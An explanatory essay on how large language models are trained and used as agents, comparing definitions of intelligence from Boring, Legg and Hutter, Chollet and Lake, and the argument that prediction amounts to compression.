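# Are Large Language Models Intelligent, and Are They Tools or Agents?

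## How language models are trained, and what is being asked about them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing units, whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. LLMs underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, translate and write computer code. They also drive software that carries out long tasks with little human help. Nobody programmed these abilities one at a time. People disagree about whether such a system is intelligent, and about whether it is a tool or an agent whose own behaviour can be dangerous. Both disputes depend partly on how developers build these systems.

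### Predicting the next token

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a simplified example in which the text is "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one of these words, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the network again. If "all" is added, the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. A chat assistant's answers are produced in the same way, one token at a time.

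The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. At each position in a training text, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes the error, called the loss. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The network then predicts the next token from the real text, whatever it had predicted before, as the same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* explains. The algorithm averages the losses over a batch of text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. To train Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, Meta repeated this process over more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

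In supervised learning, people prepare the right answers, as they did when they labelled the millions of pictures in the image collection ImageNet by hand. Predicting the next word has been called unsupervised learning because ordinary text needs no labelling, since the next word in the text is already the right answer. Many researchers now prefer the term "self-supervised" for this reason, and Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* describes it as more accepted than the older "unsupervised". For LLMs the two terms refer to the same procedure.

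Learning without labels still involves people. *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (2026) argues that those who choose and filter the data for image models build a good deal of human judgement into them. People also wrote most of the text used to train language models. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe how developers process that text by removing duplicates, stripping out menus and boilerplate, filtering for toxic content and giving extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books.

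A network can learn more than word order from predicting text. Jurafsky and Martin ask what would help to complete "The square root of 4 is" or "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Knowing arithmetic helps a network predict the end of the first sentence, and knowing literary history helps with the second. Similarly, a network that often meets "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men. Translation is a well-known case. *WebText*, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2, happened to include sentences that appear in both English and French. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a network can predict such passages better if it has learned how the two languages correspond, so it can learn to translate although nobody set translation as a task. It may also learn tasks its developers do not yet know about.

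### From base model to chat assistant

Developers call this first stage pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The output was another request of the same kind, to explain the theory of gravity. This is a reasonable continuation, since one exercise tends to follow another on a page of exercises. A base model can still answer questions if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation, for example by ending with "A:" after a question.

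All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response, and train the network to predict the responses. The network is still trained to predict the next token, but on text chosen to show the desired behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin report that a network trained this way seems to learn to follow instructions in general, including kinds it was not trained on, so the exact list of tasks may not matter much.

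Examples show the network what to output but give it little information about what to avoid. Developers therefore also collect ratings, in which a person or another LLM picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate network to imitate the ratings and then adjust the LLM towards responses that this network scores highly. The ratings are only comparative, so a preferred response can still be false. In one published collection, the preferred answer to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie is false. Jurafsky and Martin note that such data seem to help anyway, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

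Reinforcement learning has uses beyond this one. In general, a system takes an action in some situation and receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the result was. An algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, so that actions that earned reward become more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct action. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that judging whether an output is good is typically easier than writing a good one from scratch. But the system has to try new actions, because a policy that only repeats what has already earned reward can settle on a mediocre solution and never find a better one.

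For mathematics and programming, the LLM produces several answers to a problem, a computer program marks each as right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely. Developers use this method, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to improve reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

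The word "unsupervised" therefore describes only part of a present-day assistant's training, which also uses example answers, ratings and automatic marking. How much each stage contributes is unsettled. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, while post-training mainly makes it usable.

An LLM still outputs a sequence of tokens after all these stages, and people sometimes conclude that it "only predicts the next word" and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that it overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for things other than predicting web text, and that it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not show that LLMs can reason. To show that,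 they say, researchers have to examine the trained networks.

### From chat assistant to agent system

A trained network is only one part of the product people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference matters most for memory. Trott points out in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* that a bare language model is essentially stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one run to the next. The weights do not change during a chat. The assistant can refer to an earlier message because the surrounding software feeds the conversation so far into the network with each new message.

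In an LLM-based agent system, the network's output can also start other programs. Developers define a list of commands, such as searching the web, running code or ordering supplies, and the network can include these commands in its text. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, detects a command, carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the network again. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

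Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a short run of such a system. It was asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally meant for. The system searched for "Apple Remote" and retrieved a description that mentions Front Row, a media program. It then searched for "Front Row", but that search failed and returned only a list of similar titles. This result went back into the text, and the system searched for "Front Row (software)" without human help. It found that the keyboard's function keys also work and gave that as its answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe the underlying mechanism as still token prediction, with actions added to the set of possible tokens. But a mistaken command can have effects, such as placing an order, without anyone first relying on what the system wrote.

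Longer tasks need more memory than the running text provides, because a network can take in only a limited amount of text at once and long inputs take a lot of computation to process. Many harnesses therefore save notes or summaries outside the network and retrieve them later. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

People can easily credit the wrong part of a system with an ability. Trott points out that an LLM connected to a calculator will probably get more sums right than the same LLM alone, so the claim that "LLMs can do arithmetic" is incomplete until someone specifies which of the two they mean. The word "agent" needs the same care, because companies and researchers apply it to nearly any LLM that runs in a loop with access to software. Calling a system an agent in this sense leaves open whether it is one in the sense that philosophers and safety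 researchers argue about.

### Two senses of "model"

The word "model" in "large language model" means the trained network, a function with particular weights that turns text into probabilities. "Model" can also mean a representation of some domain, as a street map represents a town. Researchers use "world model" in this second sense, for an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some part of the world and that the system's behaviour depends on.

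Suppose a developer trains a network on thousands of written records of chess games, without giving it a board or the rules. The trained network is a model of chess records in the statistical sense. It may also contain a model of chess, that is, an internal record of which piece stands on which square, updated with each move. Plausible moves alone do not show that it does, because common sequences of moves recur in the records and a network could reproduce many of them without tracking the board. So the claim that LLMs "learn models" is trivially true in the statistical sense, but in the second sense it is a substantial claim about the inside of the network.

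### Intelligence and agency as separate questions

One question is whether learning useful models without supervision, or solving hard problems, is enough to make a system intelligent. The answer depends largely on which of several definitions of intelligence one uses. Another question is whether LLM-based systems are tools, which people use for their own ends, or agents, which choose actions for their effects on a goal. Definitions of an agent also differ, mainly over what else a system needs to be one.

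Four combinations of answers are possible, and none of them is absurd:

- **Intelligent and an agent.** The system resembles a capable employee who pursues an objective and adjusts when something goes wrong.
- **Intelligent but not an agent.** The system can work out the answer to a difficult question, but it has no goal that its answers serve, and whatever happens next is up to the reader.
- **An agent but not intelligent.** AI research has long used the word for very simple things. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on swarms, in which each agent is simple and the interesting behaviour appears only in the group.
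- **Neither.** The system is an elaborate text completer, and someone else decides what to do with the text.

If a trained LLM that only returns text to a reader is put in a loop with a web browser and a bank account, the case for calling the whole system an agent becomes much stronger. The weights, and so whatever the network has learned, stay the same. Intelligence and agency are not completely separate, however. Reinforcement learning can build a tendency to work towards a result into the weights themselves, and some definitions of intelligence already mention goals, which makes an intelligent system without goals hard to make sense of. Under definitions that keep the two notions apart, deciding whether a system is intelligent does not settle whether it is an agent, or vice versa.

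Whether LLMs are intelligent affects what people expect them to do. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view on which LLMs succeed mostly at tasks that resemble their training examples and become unreliable as tasks grow less similar. If that is right, a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that an LLM can handle an unusual patient's case. If LLMs have a more general ability, success in one field is better evidence of success in another, and people should expect them to cope with problems they weren't trained to solve.

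Whether people regard an LLM as a tool or an agent affects where they look for danger. If they see a tool, they will want to know who has access to it, what those users intend and how careful they are. If they see an agent, they will also want to know what it does when nobody intends any harm, which calls for testing its behaviour before release and monitoring it afterwards. Knowing that a system is highly intelligent would not show where the danger lies. A brilliant system that only answers questions could help a criminal plan a fraud, and an unintelligent one with access to a company's files could delete the wrong folder.

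## Rival definitions of intelligence

Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence, and none is generally accepted. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that two dozen prominent psychologists tried to define it in 1986 and all gave somewhat different answers. Four definitions are most relevant to LLMs: intelligence as a score on tests, as success at achieving goals in many environments, as efficiency in learning new skills, and as the ability to build causal models. The same system can rate high under one definition and zero under another.

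### Scores on tests

In 1923, the American psychologist Edwin Boring gave the best-known definition of intelligence by test score in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and admitted that people ordinarily mean something much broader by the word, but he thought a rigorous discussion of the tests could start only from there.

The definition has content because people's scores do not vary at random from one test to the next. If psychologists give a large group two intelligence tests, most people keep roughly the same rank. The separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic and verbal reasoning, also correlate with one another, though less strongly than whole tests do. Boring explained this by proposing that every part draws on both a special ability and a common factor. When the tester adds up the parts, the special abilities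 roughly cancel out and the common factor remains. Boring reserved the word "intelligence" for that factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman called it *g*, for "general intelligence", and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that some psychologists treat *g* as the definition of intelligence.

Intelligence in this sense differs from knowledge and skill. Boring mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low on the tests. He inferred only that they had become competent relatively late.

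The common factor is a pattern in the differences between people, so researchers have to look for it afresh in any other population. Boring would not count a maze as an intelligence test for rats until someone had shown that success in the maze correlates with intelligence in his sense. By the same standard, a high score on an IQ test shows that an LLM can do the test, but it takes further evidence to show that the score means what it would mean for a person. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a reason for doubt in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Tests for people rest on the assumption that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet, which may be false of an LLM.

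IQ is also a relative measure that compares a person's score with those of a population whose average is 100. Legg and Hutter thought such a scale unsuitable for machines, since one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and every advance in technology changes the population of machines.

### Success at goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of any system without comparing it to a group of humans. They looked for common features in ten definitions by psychologists. In these definitions, a person interacts with their surroundings, succeeds or fails at something there, and has to cope with situations that nobody could fully foresee. They summed this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

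Legg and Hutter expressed the phrase mathematically using the framework of reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies both observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that notices this and changes its guess will earn more. The agent's value in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect to collect there, so rewards it misses while still learning reduce its value. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.

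The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

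Suppose there are only two environments, one of 1 bit and one of 3 bits, with weights 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, for a total of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475. Agent B scores 0.6 and 1.0, for a total of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.425. A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average. The weighting favours success in simple environments, so A's lead of 0.3 there counts for 0.15, while B's lead of 0.8 in the complex environment counts for only 0.1. Complex environments can still matter if there are many of them. With four 3-bit environments, and the same scores as before in each, A's total would be 0.55 and B's would be 0.8.

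Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do better on average if simple environments carry more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

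The result depends a good deal on the weights. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which varies with the computer used to define the shortest program. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But even two bits change a weight by a factor of four. If the two environments in the worked case swapped complexities, B would win by 0.575 to 0.2125.

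The measure gives plausible rankings for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner, which keeps a table of what it did in each situation and what reward followed, scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores below this basic learner because it can only play chess. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, given everything it has observed and the weights of all possible environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

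No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact universal intelligence of a real system. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter accept this limitation for the sake of a clean definition. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully capture either. Their formula places no conditions on how the agent works internally, so it won't satisfy philosophers such as Ned Block, who hold that intelligence depends on internal processes as well as behaviour.

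### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet, who was an AI researcher at Google when he wrote his paper, objects to any definition of intelligence that requires only high performance. He argues that a person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they must have learned the game using abilities that also apply to many other tasks. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers wrote the chess knowledge into the program, so Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its victory to them.

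Developers can also use data to give a program skill. Chollet describes a program that stores game situations, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited recorded play, this lookup table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unfamiliar. He cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

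He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from the training to the test. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages these contributions, weighting each task by how much one values success at it. "Priors" are the relevant information in the system before training. "Experience" is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, so noise and repetition cost a quick learner nothing. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of a good solution that still has to come from somewhere, once one has the initial system and the simplest behaviour that succeeded in training.

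Two systems could both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with generalisation difficulty 0.6. If the quick learner needs experience of 0.2 and the slow learner needs 0.5, the first scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. A test of skill alone would show no difference between them.

Unlimited data does not help a system on this measure. Experience is in the denominator, so a skill counts for less the more experience it took to learn. And if the training covers every situation in the test, the simplest behaviour that worked in training also passes the test, so generalisation difficulty falls to zero and the task adds nothing to the score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this approach as a shift from the outcome of learning to the process, and finds the same idea in the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity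 to acquire capacity".

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible systems. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, but no athlete is fit for the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is similarly broad, but it is specialised for the kinds of things people do. For example, people come close to the best answer when they look for the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb when they look for the longest. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, which for now should be those that matter to people.

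In 2019 Chollet also published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises the more basic doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence may not reduce to efficient learning, though efficient learning is surely one manifestation of it. Chollet himself offers his definition as a useful guide for research and allows that others may be valid in other contexts.

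### Building causal models

A definition of intelligence can also concern what a learner comes to know, not only how well or how quickly it performs. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two accounts of learning. In pattern recognition, the learner finds features that predict something, such as the right label for a picture or the move that will earn the most points. In model building, which Lake and colleagues call the hallmark of human-level learning, the learner works out what causes what. It can then explain what it observes, imagine what would have happened in other circumstances, and plan. The paper is about human-like learning and does not propose a strict definition of intelligence, but its contrast suggests defining a system as intelligent to the extent that it builds causal models of its world and can use them.

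A tower of wooden blocks shows the difference. Most people can judge whether the tower will fall and what would probably happen if someone bumped the table, glued two blocks together or replaced the wooden blocks with lead ones. Lake and colleagues describe a neural network that matched people at predicting whether small towers in photographs would fall, but it had trained on 100,000 to 200,000 scenes and could answer only that one question, for towers of two to four blocks. People need no new training for the other questions, perhaps because they run something like a rough physical simulation in their heads. Infants have the beginnings of this knowledge at two months, when they expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another.

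The main example in the paper is *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN trained on the game for the equivalent of 924 hours and reached less than a tenth of the performance of a professional human player who had practiced for about two hours. A later version reached 96% of the human's performance but also needed far more play than a person does. Lake and colleagues give equal weight to what people can do with their knowledge afterwards. Someone who understands *Frostbite* can immediately try for the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a few points, or touch every ice floe exactly once. DQN would need substantial retraining for each new goal, because it had learned only which actions tend to raise the score.

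One reviewer objected that DQN starts from nothing, while people come to the game with years of other experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since a machine that learns as people do would also have to bring rich prior knowledge to each new task. LLMs do bring a great deal from pretraining, but it may consist of causal models or only of a very large stock of patterns.

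### Five hard cases

Some systems count as intelligent under one definition but not under another. In the table, "chess engine" means a program like Deep Blue, whose engineers programmed in its knowledge of the game. A clustering algorithm groups unlabelled items by similarity, for example a shop's customers by what they buy.

| System | Test scores (Boring) | Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Causal models (Lake and colleagues) |
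|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Cannot take the tests | Close to the bottom: one fixed response, useful in few environments | None: it learns nothing | None: it reacts to a reading |
| Chess engine | Cannot take the tests | Very low, despite excellent chess | None: engineers supplied the skill | Contains a model of chess but did not build it |
| Clustering algorithm | Cannot take the tests | Undefined until someone links its groups to actions and rewards | Low: it learns without labels, but only one kind of task | None: its groups reflect similarity and leave out causes |
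| Young child | A score relative to other children of the same age | Probably high next to simple learners, but nobody has measured it | High: new skills from little experience | High: the standard example |
| LLM | High on many tests, but the scores may not mean what they mean for people | Probably high for tasks in text, but nobody can calculate it | Depends on how one counts pretraining | Depends on what the network has learned |

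Legg and Hutter's measure gives even a thermostat a score slightly above zero, because its one response will earn some reward in some environment. The measure has no threshold above which a system counts as intelligent. Carson Johnston accepts a similar result in Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*. Under Johnston's tentative definition, a system with a single function has some intelligence if it carries out that function flexibly and adaptively. Johnston concedes that the definition may be too thin to be useful. An ordinary thermostat might not qualify under it, because it always responds to a given temperature in the same way.

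People disagree about whether a child is intelligent because children know little but learn fast. Legg and Hutter trace the disagreement to time scale, meaning whether a system must handle a task at once or can learn first. Under their own measure, an agent scores higher both for starting out competent and for improving quickly, because each brings it more reward. Chollet judges intelligence by the speed of learning and treats what the child can already do only as a starting point.

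Applying Chollet's definition to an LLM also requires choosing what to count as the learner. In his scheme, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the trained network is a "skill program" that it produces. The trillions of tokens in pretraining then count as experience, to the extent that they are relevant and new, and the procedure looks inefficient compared with a child. But a trained LLM can also learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt. If one treats the trained LLM as the learner, whatever it already knows about the task counts as priors, and the new examples count as experience.

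Either way, someone has to estimate how much of the training text was relevant, which is very hard. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses an AI system that had recently solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's long-standing geometry problems. She considers it creative to bring together two unexpected ideas that work. But she does not know how to judge whether a system has transferred its ability to a new area when it has trained on practically everything, especially in mathematics.

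### Where goals enter

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes goals. Their formula adds up the value *V* that an agent achieves in each environment, and *V* cannot be calculated without a reward. They considered whether a system could be intelligent without having any objective, and answered that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But their formula does not require the system to want anything. They define an agent as any rule that turns a history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action, and the reward may be only the tester's way of keeping score. An LLM that answers exam questions can score well on such a measure whether or not it is trying to get good marks.

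Building a model doesn't require a goal. Lake and colleagues mention planning as one use of a model among others, and in *Frostbite* the same understanding of the game serves someone who wants a high score and someone who wants a low one. A system might build an accurate causal model of the weather and produce forecasts without working towards any outcome. It would be intelligent on the model-building view and could be so without being an agent. On Legg and Hutter's definition, someone would have to set it a goal, such as accurate forecasts, before its intelligence could be measured.

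Chollet's position lies between these two. Every task in his scheme has a scoring rule that sets a standard of success, but he explicitly leaves aside why a system should try to meet it.

### Whether there is a single scale

Tim Crane, a philosopher at Central European University, thinks the search for the general nature of intelligence is a mistake. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he calls intelligence an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality. To call an action intelligent is to judge that someone did it well in a particular context. People also call someone intelligent who is poor at mathematics but has a sharp understanding of others, and IQ tests leave such cases out by what he calls a narrow stipulation. Crane argues that there are facts about which cognitive capacities people have, but no single scale for ranking people, animals and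 machines, with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also doubts that there is one ability called intelligence, according to *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of interviews in the magazine *Undark*. She says that some abilities can interfere with each other. The drive to reach a particular result quickly differs from the drive to explore the unknown for no obvious benefit, which small children do for hours. If a gain in one ability can come with a loss in another, a single total would hide the difference. In the same set of interviews, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defines intelligence as learning from data and adapting to circumstances, and sees no reason to deny that AI systems have it.

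Mitchell's objection concerns LLMs in particular. A person's skill at one kind of problem is often a good guide to their skill at similar problems, but an LLM's is a much poorer guide. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged intelligence". Her example in The Yale Review is a school problem about how many kiwis someone picked over three days. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and several models did dramatically worse on problems altered this way. The models were older than today's, so the result is weak evidence about current failures, but it does show that an LLM's high score on one set of problems need not carry over to nearly identical ones.

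Scott Alexander defends a looser notion of intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), comparing it with strength. Strength has no hidden essence, but the boxer Mike Tyson is still stronger than Alexander's grandmother, in the sense that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things that tend to go together. Whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one might box better and the other lift more. The word "strength" would be worthless only if these abilities were unrelated. Alexander cites correlations of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admission test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He adds that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT.

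This is a good answer to the claim that a concept needs a hidden nature or an exact scale to be useful. Evaluative concepts also allow rough comparisons, since people sensibly call one person fitter or healthier than another. The answer works less well against Mitchell, because correlations among people do not show that the same abilities go together in LLMs. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows only that some abilities rose together when developers built a better model, which is enough to call GPT-4 more intelligent than GPT-3 in Alexander's sense. An LLM and a person are harder to compare, because an LLM may solve a research problem in mathematics and still lack abilities that nearly every adult has. This comparison is more like the one between Tyson and Schwarzenegger, and people who disagree about it may have different tasks in mind.

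## The argument that learning good models without supervision is intelligence

People who regard LLMs as intelligent often point to how they learn. Nobody labelled the text or listed the facts in it, yet the networks came to translate, do arithmetic and answer questions. The model-building argument turns this observation into three premises:

1. To predict data well is to compress them well.
2. Compressing rich data far enough requires capturing the structure of whatever produced them.
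3. A system that captures this structure and reuses it on new problems is intelligent.

If all three claims are true, a network that predicts text well enough and can reuse what it has learned is intelligent. The link between prediction and compression is mathematical, while the link between compression and the source of the data is a conjecture with some evidence. Whether reusable structure amounts to intelligence depends partly on how one defines the term.

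### Prediction as compression

Lossless compression means rewriting a file in fewer bits, or binary digits, so that the original can be recovered exactly. A code of *n* bits can distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, so three bits can identify one of eight symbols. If the eight symbols are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/8 and takes three bits. If some are more likely than others, a code can save space by making those symbols shorter, as Morse code does with the letter E. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out that the best possible code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol of probability *p*.

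Suppose a predictor gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next in a text. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. A predictor that guesses, treating eight tokens as equally likely, needs 3 bits for each, or 9 in total. An overconfident predictor can do worse than guessing. If the first predictor had given the last token a probability of only 1/128, that token would have taken 7 bits, bringing the total to 10.

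The number of bits needed to encode a word is the same quantity as the LLM's training loss on that word, apart from the base of the logarithm. A loss of 0.82 on the word "all" corresponds to about 1.18 bits. Lowering the average loss therefore lowers the number of bits needed to encode the text using the network.

Arithmetic coding turns the predictions into a file. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities, and keeps the part for the token that occurs. The sender then divides that part in the same way for the next token. After tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and it takes about six binary digits to specify a number inside it. A receiver with the same network can repeat the divisions and recover the tokens.

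Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Although Chinchilla had trained on text, it also compressed fragments of photographs to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and fragments of recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Random data did not shrink, because they contain no pattern to exploit.

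These percentages leave out the network, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the file and the network together come to about 14,000% of the original gigabyte. With the network included, compression saves space only on terabytes of data, which is the scale of the text used in pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take up about 810 gigabytes, and its 15 trillion training tokens amount to tens of terabytes of text. Even at Chinchilla's rate of compression, a complete copy of that text would not fit into the weights.

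One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by treating continuations that add few bits as likely. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete photographs from the left half of each row of pixels, and the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that prediction and compression are equivalent to within two bits for compressors that preserve order, meaning that inputs earlier in alphabetical order get earlier codes. It also proves that the equivalence fails for compressors in general if some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, as cryptographers widely believe.

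Good compression does not always make good prediction possible. For example, a file might list the product of two huge prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them later to recover the product. A predictor that reads from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. But the model-building argument requires only that good prediction makes good compression possible, and this holds.

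### From compression to the source of the data

Supervised learning comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a network does well on enough labelled examples, relative to the number of functions it could have learned, it will very probably do well on new examples from the same source. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee. The network learns to predict the next word, but its developers care about something else, such as translation, and it is not obvious why getting better at prediction should help with that.

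Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, proposed an explanation in a lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises his argument. He considers two files, where *X* is a large body of unlabelled data and *Y* contains examples of the task one cares about. A good enough compressor, given both files, will use patterns in *X* to shorten its description of *Y*.

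Sutskever made this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that also appears in Legg and Hutter's formula. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post on the lecture, gives the central equation:

*K*(*X*, *Y*) = *K*(*X*) + *K*(*Y*|*X*)

This holds up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the total. *K*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *Y* given *X* as input. Suppose the shortest program for *X* has 1,000 bits and the shortest for *Y* alone has 400, but *Y* needs only 150 bits once *X* is available. A single program of about 1,150 bits can then output both files, while two separate programs would take 1,400. The 250 bits saved measure the structure that the two files share. If *X* is random noise, it shares no structure with *Y* and no bits are saved. An ideal compressor will therefore extract whatever help the unlabelled data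 contain, but they may contain none.

No computer can run the ideal compressor. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network is a rough search through possible programs, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal. This is the weakest step in the lecture. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) compares transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, with Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that averages over every program that could have generated the data. Both predict the next symbol, but there is no general mathematical equivalence between them. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) argues that pretraining approximates an upper bound on the joint complexity of the data and the network. But gzip also gives an upper bound on a file's complexity, and such a bound means little unless it is close to the true value,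 which nobody can calculate. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* adds that the theory ignores how long a program takes to run.
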